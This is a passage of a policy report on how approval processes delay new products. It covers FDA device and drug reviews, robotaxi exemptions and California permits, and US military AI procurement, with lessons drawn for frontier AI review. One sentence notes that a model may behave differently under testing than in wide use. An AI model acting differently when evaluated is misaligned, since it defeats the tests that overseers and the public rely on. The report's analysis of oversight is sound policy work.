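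Stern estimated the cost of this delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market. Drugs show no such penalty. Stern's thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), cites earlier work by Carpenter and colleagues in which the first drug in a market was approved just over a week faster than the second.

Stern tested whether reviews take longer because reviewers need time to understand a new technology, and found that technological novelty explained little of the difference in review times across her sample of heart devices once she took account of whether the device's category was new. For example, the FDA approved its first implanted defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in the 1980s. From 1997 it put some redesigned models into new categories, and the first device in each of these categories still faced a longer review, although the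 agency already understood the technology.

The lack of clear instructions seems to have mattered more. Approval times fell after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. The drop was about 40%, according to a draft of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014). By telling firms earlier what evidence it wanted, the agency could therefore shorten some reviews without lowering its standards. However, the FDA may have written guidelines for devices it was already learning to review faster, so the guidelines may not account for the whole improvement.

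The study also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers. Long reviews may have discouraged firms that were short of cash, but small firms may have other reasons for avoiding new markets. Approval records also omit devices that firms abandoned before applying.

Evidence from easing the rules supports the same conclusion. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied device types that the FDA had moved into less strictly regulated classes. Firms then produced more and better new technologies, with the largest gains among smaller and less experienced firms. Severe adverse events did not increase. But the FDA chose which types to move, and it probably chose ones it already understood well. The result therefore supports relaxing the rules for established products more than it supports lighter review of new ones.

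### What the extra testing bought

To judge whether a delay was worthwhile, researchers must also measure what the testing revealed. Grennan and Town did this for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed arteries, using data from 2004 to 2013. During those years, a maker could sell a stent in the European Union after showing that it was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof of effectiveness, which usually meant larger trials, so makers tended to sell in Europe first.

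On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of 10 months later, or 17 months later for the more advanced, drug-coated type. About 81% of the European products never reached the United States, but these products accounted for only 23% of the stents European doctors used.

American patients got better-tested stents in return. The typical stent entering the US market had been through 28 months of trials with 1,313 patients, compared with 19 months and 280 patients for stents entering the European market with published trials. At the industry estimate of $1.6 million a month, the extra nine months of trials cost about $14 million.

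The larger trials gave much more precise results. If a complication affects 10% of patients, a study of 280 people estimates its rate to within about 3.5 percentage points either way. A study of 1,313 narrows this to about 1.6 points. A doctor choosing between two stents can then be more confident that a difference between them is real.

To find out whether doctors used this information, Grennan and Town compared two groups of stents sold in Europe: those in trials for the US market and those that were not. Doctors were about equally unsure of both groups at first. As the trials went on, use of the stents being tested rose and became steadier. The other stents showed neither pattern. Doctors seemed to have learned from the American trials and to have learned almost nothing from using the stents on their own patients.

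The economists then estimated how much testing would produce the largest total benefit to patients and makers after costs. They found that requiring trials 16 or 17 months longer than the European rules did would be best, raising the total benefit by about 4% to 6%. US policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum, so most of the American delay appears to have been justified for stents.

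The best length of extra testing depends on the estimates of how uncertain doctors were about the quality of new stents and how much each month of testing taught them. If they had been half as uncertain, or had learned one-fifth as much each month, almost none of the extra testing would have been worthwhile. If trials had been five times as informative, the best extra length would have fallen to between 9 and 11 months, and the total benefit would have risen by 13% to 15%.

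Monitoring after approval could benefit patients even more. If doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, makers would need no additional trials before sale, and the total benefit could rise by as much as 18%. But nobody in Europe was systematically collecting data linking stents to patients' results. The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty about generative AI devices before sale could fail for the same reason, unless makers or hospitals record how patients fare.

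The study takes the supply of new stents as given, so it doesn't show whether the prospect of longer trials would stop firms from inventing them. It also can't measure the value of basic safety testing, because both systems required it.

Europe has since tightened its device rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026), a review of the research, notes that until recently the evidence that the resulting delays reduced innovation came largely from manufacturers' own reports. A newer economic model gives a reason to expect this effect: patents run from the date of filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell a device under protection. The model estimates that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. Europe has not tried this policy, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

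### Deadlines and user fees

Governments can also speed up reviews by hiring more reviewers and setting deadlines. Under a 1992 law, the FDA began charging drug companies fees and used the money to hire more staff. In return, it committed to decide on most ordinary applications within 12 months, later cut to 10, and on most priority ones within six.

The median approval time for standard new drugs in the US fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (US General Accounting Office, 2002). Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because approval times were already falling before the law that introduced industry fees to fund drug reviews. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) attributes about two-thirds of the decline to the user-fee laws. Industry fees may not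 be essential, since taxpayers could also pay for more reviewers.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under these laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It estimated that drugs the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew caused the loss of no more than 56,000 years of life, a figure that excludes injuries from drugs that stayed on sale. It also estimated that drug makers gained $7 billion to $11 billion, which increased the reward for developing new drugs.

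Deadlines may also have affected the quality of decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the last weeks before the FDA's deadlines. Drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe safety warning, as drugs approved at other times. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, for example, about 10% of those approved just before a deadline would be withdrawn.

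Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are very imprecise. The true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.3 and 27.8. FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal. They said the researchers had recorded some drugs incorrectly, and that the association was no longer statistically significant with the agency's records. The researchers corrected their data and maintained that the main result held.

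Hurried reviewers are one possible explanation. Another is that difficult applications take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and difficult drugs may be more dangerous. The study's comparison group weakens this second explanation because it included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which should also be difficult cases. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern in a larger dataset. Deadlines seem likely to reduce safety somewhat, but nobody has measured well by how much. Based on the figures from Philipson and colleagues, the gains from faster reviews could still outweigh the harm.

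### What carries over to other kinds of AI

Stern's finding about guidelines probably applies well beyond medicine, because it concerns how officials and applicants communicate. The first developer to go through a new kind of review can expect the longest wait, and an agency can shorten it by publishing guidelines on the evidence it wants. The length of the delay is harder to apply to AI. The pioneer's extra 7.2 months is more than four times the 49 days a model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's capability index.

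The research on deadlines also suggests that officials with a 30-day limit for reviewing frontier models may make many of their decisions just before it expires, as the FDA did with drugs. Extra staff could relieve some of this pressure, but only if the agency can hire people who know how to test the models.

The reasons behind the best length for a stent trial are useful for thinking about AI testing, even though the length itself doesn't apply to AI models. Grennan and Town found that testing was most valuable when people knew little about a product's quality and learned a lot from the tests. The first condition clearly holds for a new frontier model. The second is less certain, because a model may behave differently in a test than it does with millions of users.

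The method used to evaluate stents would also be difficult to apply to AI. It relies partly on doctors' choices, which is reasonable when doctors care about the patients who would be harmed. The users of an AI model may have little reason to care about harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack, so a popular model could be a dangerous one. Learning after release may be easier than it was for stents, since a developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, though often not what they do with the answers.

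A change control plan would be hard to write for a general-purpose model. The maker of the head-scan software could set a pass mark because the software had one job. A chatbot has so many uses that no single test can show an update is safe for all of them. A developer and a regulator could still agree in advance on tests for a few specific dangers.

The medical studies provide the least evidence on whether a review at release would slow the building of the next frontier model. Peltzman and Rogers found that stricter rules meant fewer new products, but a drug or device earns its maker nothing until it is on sale. An AI model can help to build its successor before it is released, so a similar review might slow development much less.

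## Why do driverless vehicles need years of permits?

Driverless cars fall between drugs and AI models in how much use a developer can get from them before approval. Developers can run their driving software on public roads for years with a person behind the wheel, and what the cars encounter there helps improve the next version. To remove the person and charge for rides, a developer needs more permissions from several authorities.

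### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driving

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and states decide who or what may drive them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards but doesn't approve new models before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA investigates if one appears not to.

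These standards don't stop software from driving. A self-driving vehicle that keeps the usual human controls needs no special approval from the agency, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* Levin notes in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses modified Jaguars. Waymo has therefore not needed this approval.

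Manufacturers run into trouble with vehicle safety standards when they remove a car's manual controls. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) quotes the brake standard, which requires "a foot control". A car without a brake pedal fails that standard, even if no human will ever drive it. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, asked for a temporary exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors and window glass, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026).

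No federal standard, including those eight, measures how well the software drives. A vehicle with a brake pedal can currently meet the standards even if its software drives badly, while one without a pedal can't, however well it drives. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to help write the first standards for driving performance.

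### How an exemption works

Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations lets NHTSA temporarily exempt a manufacturer from particular standards. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds: economic hardship for small manufacturers, a new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle, or a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. Robotaxi makers have mainly relied on the last. The applicant explains how its design differs from each standard it fails and argues that the whole vehicle is still safe enough. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest.

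NHTSA publishes a notice, asks the applicant for anything missing, invites public comment and then decides. Zoox applied on 22 August 2025, and NHTSA opened the comment period 201 days later, on 11 March 2026, after Zoox had answered its questions. The comment period lasted 30 days, and NHTSA decided 111 days after it closed. More than half of the 342 days passed before the public could comment. A more complete application might have shortened this stage, which is presumably why the new guidance describes at length what applicants should send.

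An exemption on the overall-safety ground covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year and lasts two years. The manufacturer can apply to renew it, and vehicles already built under it stay legal for life, subject to its conditions.

A limit of 2,500 a year makes a purpose-built vehicle hard to finance. Suppose that designing one and equipping a factory costs $1 billion. That comes to $200,000 per vehicle, before parts and labour, if it is spread over the 5,000 vehicles that one exemption allows, compared with $10,000 if it is spread over 100,000. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's strategy depends on producing Tesla's Cybercab by the millions, but the first million would take 400 years at 2,500 a year.

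The limit matters less to a company that is still small. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it received its exemption (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*). So far, the limit has probably affected decisions about factories more than the number of cars on the road.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, NHTSA announced a streamlined version of the process but kept the limit on the number of vehicles. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that critics had rightly faulted Part 555 for "taking years". The main change is to move some of the oversight to after the exemption is granted. The agency can approve a vehicle for limited operation, then widen the permitted places and conditions as the software improves, without a new application each time.

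NHTSA also opened a separate programme for research and demonstration vehicles to American manufacturers. Zoox took about two months to get permission for demonstration rides under this programme. In July 2026, the agency issued an interim rule that lets it apply an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption was granted. A manufacturer can now start production while it waits for a decision, but it bears the loss if the agency refuses.

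Rewriting the standards would be the bigger change. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software drives, and it says that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has revised the other standards too. The Next Web expects the brake rule to take effect in 2026, while Primary Ignition says that is unlikely before 2028. A company has to choose between building a car with pedals and one without before it knows which forecast is right.

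### Four vehicles from petition to outcome

| Vehicle | Start | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro's R2 delivery vehicle | Petition, October 2018 | Exemption, February 2020 | About 15 months |
| Cruise Origin | Petition, February 2022 | No decision; General Motors shelved the vehicle in July 2024 | 29 months |
| Zoox robotaxi, demonstration rides | Application, June 2025 | Exemption, August 2025 | About 2 months |
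| Zoox robotaxi, commercial rides | Application, August 2025 | Exemption, July 2026 | 11 months |
| Tesla Cybercab | No petition; paid rides began September 2026 | Investigation unresolved in early November 2026 | 2 months so far |

Nuro had the easiest case because its R2 was a small, slow grocery delivery vehicle with no room for people, and needed exemption only from rules on mirrors, the windscreen and the reversing camera. Nuro still waited 15 months for the exemption, which allowed 5,000 vehicles over two years. It never mass-produced a delivery vehicle, and in 2024 it turned to licensing its software to other companies. A quicker decision would probably not have changed either outcome.

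The Origin was a shuttle with facing seats that General Motors (GM) planned to build for Cruise, its robotaxi company. GM had petitioned in 2018 for an exemption for a Chevrolet Bolt without manual controls, and withdrew the petition in 2020. When GM shelved the Origin, its chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that switching to the next Bolt would remove the regulatory uncertainty around the Origin's unusual design and cost much less per vehicle. Cruise could still use its software in a car with a steering wheel. The exemption process seems to have contributed to GM's decision to shelve the Origin, though Cruise had by then been out of driverless service for nine months for other reasons.

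The 11-month figure for Zoox understates how long the company took to get federal permission for paid rides. In July 2022, Zoox said that its vehicle met every federal standard and needed no exemption, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road*. NHTSA investigated that claim until August 2025, when it granted the demonstration exemption and required Zoox to remove or cover its statements of compliance. Permission for paid rides came four years after the original claim. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes it as the first Part 555 exemption for a passenger-carrying automated vehicle without manual controls.

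Tesla has returned to the position that Zoox gave up by certifying the Cybercab itself. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Twelve days later, Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that the agency had demanded answers under oath, with $139 million at stake. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had certified cars with temporary controls and then removed the controls.

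Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole reply confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab broke any standard. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in Tesla's public answer, so outsiders can't judge the company's argument.

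If Tesla wins, it will have skipped both the wait and the limit on numbers, but if it loses, it may have to recall cars it has already sold or put into service. Musk has repeatedly blamed red tape for the Cybercab's late arrival. But SlashGear's *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* notes that the first production car left the factory in April 2026 while the software for unsupervised driving was late.

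Whether driverless trucks get an exemption from safety rules can depend on who holds office. Federal rules require a driver to put warning devices on the road around a stopped truck, which a driverless truck can't do. *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks* (Hayek, 2026) reports that Waymo and the trucking company Aurora asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Biden administration refused, and Aurora sued. The Trump administration gave Aurora a three-month waiver in October 2025, extended it several times, and approved a five-year exemption in October 2026.

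### California's two sets of permits

Two state agencies regulate driverless vehicles in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in them and charge for it.

Under the rules that applied to Cruise, a company first needed a DMV permit to test with a trained safety driver, which required $5 million of insurance or an equivalent bond. The next DMV permit allowed testing with nobody at the wheel, but the company had to keep a communication link to the car and give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with it. A DMV deployment permit then allowed the public to use the cars. The CPUC also issued pilot permits for free rides and deployment permits for paid ones, and it required the matching DMV permit first.

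Cruise climbed both ladders in San Francisco:

| Date | Agency | What Cruise could now do |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DMV | Test with a safety driver |
| October 2020 | DMV | Test with nobody in the car |
| June 2021 | CPUC | Give the public free driverless rides |
| September 2021 | DMV | Deploy driverless cars at night |
| June 2022 | CPUC | Charge for driverless rides at night in part of the city |
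| August 2023 | CPUC | Charge across the city at any hour |

Seven years passed between Cruise's first permit and its first driverless fare, but Cruise spent most of that time building a car that could drive itself. The last reviews by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) are a better measure of official delay. Cruise applied in November 2021 to charge for night rides and got an answer in about seven months. The expansion to all hours took about eight months, during which the commission twice postponed its vote. San Francisco officials objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire crews, but they had no veto, and the commission approved the permit by three votes to one.

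### What ended Cruise

Cruise kept its full permit for 75 days. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

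Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to play the whole video and rely on it to show what happened, but that connection problems had interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although many employees already knew about it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

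On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, the company stopped its driverless service in the other states where it operated. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. That December, GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

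The loss of the permits can't explain this on its own. Cruise lost them only in California, and it resumed testing with safety drivers in Arizona and Texas in 2024. But it had lost its main source of fares and its best showcase, and 14 months after losing the permits it still had no driverless service anywhere.

Cruise's conduct hurt the company more than the modest fines suggest, because it was one of the reasons for the suspension. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, the DMV might still have acted on safety grounds, but it would have had less reason to doubt the company's later statements. Waymo operated in the same city under the same rules and kept its permits, so it is hard to blame the permit system in general.

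GM gave financial reasons for stopping, citing growing competition and the time and resources it would need to expand the business. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, including a loss of $2.7 billion in 2023. Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 although no regulator had suspended it, so costs can be enough to end such a programme. Costs probably made GM willing to stop, and the collision and Cruise's handling of it explain the timing. Slow permits explain little of the decision, since Cruise had already obtained every permit it needed to charge for rides in San Francisco.

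### Legislators and the rules still missing

Only Congress can raise the limit of 2,500, because it is written into the statute. The House passed a bill in 2017 that would have raised it in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed the bill. House members revived the idea in 2026, but the limit was still 2,500 that autumn.

Driverless trucks have come closer to getting a federal law of their own. The BUILD America 250 Act includes a first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. NACo (2026), the association of US counties, describes the act as a $580 billion bill for roads and transit. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2, according to Basenor's *Trump Admin Orders NHTSA to Fast-Track National AV Rules*. In mid-June, senators were still writing their version, with a deadline of 30 September. Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators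 acknowledge* (2026) reports that they blamed the slow progress on the number of committees involved. Disputes over other parts of the bill can therefore delay the rules for trucks.

Legislators can delay a service by leaving an old law in place, as they have in Washington, D.C. The city allows driverless cars only for testing, with a human safety driver at the wheel. Waymo announced in 2025 that it would open to passengers there in 2026, and by July 2026 it had driven more than 300,000 miles in the city. A revised council bill, which went to a committee vote in November, would allow service by 2028, with no more than 800 vehicles across all companies, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. That would be about two years later than Waymo planned.

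The safety of the cars is only part of the dispute. Unions fear for drivers' jobs, and the bill would give rideshare drivers the right to organise. Its sponsor, Charles Allen, also wants to avoid a repeat of Uber and Lyft, which arrived before the city had any rules for them. More test miles can't settle these issues. In Nevada, the Teamsters union backed a bill to require a trained human in heavy trucks, which passed the state senate but not the assembly.

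### How much safety the delay costs

The most detailed crash figures come from Waymo itself. In 2025, Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure has a wide margin of error. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars. Insurance claims are harder for a company to define in its own favour, but Waymo staff also helped write this study.

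These results provide little evidence about Tesla or Zoox, which use different software. They also can't show that robotaxis prevent deaths. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Crash rates leave out some of the problems cities complain about. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes traffic jams on 4 July and cars that malfunctioned during power cuts. Zoox issued a recall after one of its robotaxis drove into the scene of a fire. Even without a crash, a stalled car can cause harm by blocking an ambulance. The Trump administration, which has relaxed other rules for these vehicles, is now working on requirements for how they behave on the road, according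 to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

Even if the figures are right, the number of deaths a delay causes depends on how many cars it keeps off the road. Suppose 2,500 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, or 125 million miles in total. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering that distance would be involved in about 1.5 deaths. If robotaxis prevented 80% of these, delaying the fleet by a year would cause about one additional death. With a million robotaxis, it would cause about 480.

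On these assumptions, an 11-month review of a first small fleet causes few additional deaths unless it delays everything that follows. A limit that prevents mass production for a decade could cause thousands. But a small fleet limits the damage from a fault that nobody has found. Cruise had to recall 950 cars to correct their software after one dragged a woman along a street, and the permit process had not revealed the fault.

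## What holds up military and government AI prototypes?

A company that builds AI for the US military may have only one possible customer, whereas a robotaxi company can sell rides to anyone once it has its permits. The military can't buy in quantity until Congress provides the money, so a prototype can perform well in trials and still never enter service.

### Money for prototypes and money for purchase

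Congress funds the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) through separate accounts. Research and development money is for building and testing prototypes, while procurement money is for buying finished equipment in quantity. An office that developed a successful drone with research money generally can't use the same account to buy a thousand more.

The troops who would use the product often belong to a different organisation from the office that paid for the prototype. Their service has to request the money to buy it, and may have other priorities. People in the defence industry call the gap between prototype and purchase the "valley of death" because start-ups can run out of cash while they wait.

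Suppose a start-up gives a successful demonstration in March 2027. If everything goes well, the purchase follows this calendar:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | The demonstration succeeds |
| Summer 2027 | The service puts the purchase in its spending plan for fiscal year 2029 |
| Autumn 2027 | The defence secretary's staff and the White House budget office review the plan |
| February 2028 | The president sends the budget request to Congress |
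| Spring to autumn 2028 | Congressional committees and both chambers act on the request |
| 1 October 2028 | Fiscal year 2029 begins, and the service can buy |

This takes 19 months. A demonstration in September 2027 would miss the summer plan, so the service would usually have to wait for fiscal year 2030, which begins 25 months after the demonstration. Seraphin's *Streamlining Defense Procurement to Bridge the Valley of Death* calls getting money for most new ideas "essentially a two-year effort".

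Four congressional committees handle most of the work of approving and funding military AI programmes. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the National Defense Authorization Act, which approves programmes and sets rules for them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write a separate bill that provides the money, and they can give a programme less than the armed services committees approved.

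Congress often finishes its spending bills late and passes a stopgap bill, called a continuing resolution, to keep the government running. These stopgap bills generally forbid new programmes, according to the Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress set up to study the defence budget process and on which Seraphin served. In the example, if the full appropriation passed in February 2029, the purchase would be delayed by another four months. The commission proposed letting the department start new programmes under stopgap funding, Breaking Defense reported.

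Congress can also make exceptions. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that in December 2026 the White House requested that munitions and the Golden Dome missile shield be exempted from the next stopgap bill. A start-up's first product is much less likely to get such an exemption.

The slow calendar has some benefits. The commission credited the existing process with bringing analysis into spending decisions and making officials consider costs several years ahead. A product that works in a demonstration may still be a worse use of money than other things the service needs.

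### When the technology isn't ready

Delays also have causes other than money. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 104 of the department's costliest weapon programmes. It found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. That average includes very large and complex weapons, so it is a poor guide to how long software takes.

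The department also has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which should take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Faster approval would do little to speed up these programmes, because their developers still had to make the technology work. GAO recommended that programmes on this route start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately.

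### Project Maven, from prototype to budget line

The military can start using an AI prototype long before deciding how to fund it permanently, as it did with Project Maven. The Defense Department launched Maven in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, with about $70 million for its first year. Analysts were using its first algorithms by that December.

Maven had advantages that most prototypes lack. The deputy secretary of defence created it, and the military already had the drones and the video. The software helped human analysts study images and did not fire anything, so it didn't need the special review for autonomous weapons.

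Maven took more than six and a half years from its launch to become a permanent programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over its image analysis in 2023, and that November Maven became a "program of record", with an established place in the budget.

In May 2024, the Army gave the software company Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources for commanders. The contract announcement still called the system a prototype. A year later, the Defense Department raised the contract's limit by $795 million, to almost $1.3 billion.

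### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Senior officials at the Department of Defense must approve some AI weapons before developers can finish building them. The department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out the rules and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

The directive requires one approval before formal development and another before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for real operations. For smaller programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, so a company can build an early prototype without the first approval. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must sign both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs the first, and the under secretary for acquisition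 and sustainment also signs the second.

At the first review, these officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for instructions. The project must have a plan for realistic testing and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look at the test results and check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

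Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, and that target only objects;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting only objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

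The directive also doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

Whether a drone needs the review depends partly on what counts as selecting a target. If an operator picks out a particular group of tanks and the drone attacks them, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt. If the operator tells the drone to hunt for any tank of a certain model, the operator has chosen only a type of target, so the drone selects its own targets and needs the review. Software changes can also bring a weapon under review. For example, an approved weapon needs both approvals again if its makers retrain it for a substantially different kind of target that the earlier review didn't cover.

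The directive sets no deadline for either decision, and there is little evidence that the review has delayed many weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The review may still have changed what companies built without leaving any record of a delay, since a developer could avoid it by having an operator choose the targets.

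The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch criticises this as a loophole. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Frontier models have probably not faced this review. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says that no frontier model is publicly known to be used inside a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic's refusal to allow this use of its models still led to a dispute with the department.

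The review may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by December.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego worried the department would rush the change. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a bill with rules on human judgment, though Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves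 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

### Operational testing

Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specifications, while operational tests check whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. Each service runs its own tests, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees those for major programmes. By law, a major weapon programme generally can't move to full-scale production until it has finished its initial operational testing and the director has reported on the results.

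The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that displays information over a soldier's view, is an augmented-reality product rather than an AI programme, but it faced the same testing and funding reviews. In operational tests in 2022, most of the soldiers reported at least one symptom, such as headache, nausea or eyestrain. Congress then refused the Army's request for $400 million to buy more headsets and allowed $40 million to develop a better version.

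GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) reports that the Army's headset programme still had no operational capability after three acquisition efforts in eight years. Tests delayed the headset, but they kept the Army from spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a version that made soldiers ill.

In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025). This is a cut of about 51%. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

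Critics replied that DOT&E exists because the services had not tested their own weapons well enough. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the cut would lead to service members' deaths (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Her office noted in a later letter that the department had removed programmes from DOT&E's oversight list, including a new Army assault aircraft meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters.

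Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that cutting staff at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office could speed up fielding, but feared the loss of independent oversight. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that the cut might make the office's second opinions worse without affecting safety.

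Fewer testers may not mean faster decisions. The FDA shortened its drug reviews partly by hiring more reviewers. DOT&E must still approve test plans for the programmes it oversees, so a smaller staff could take longer to approve each plan. The cut is more likely to save time if the office oversees fewer programmes or examines them less closely, but then Congress may learn about problems like those with the headset later or not at all.

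### Authority to operate

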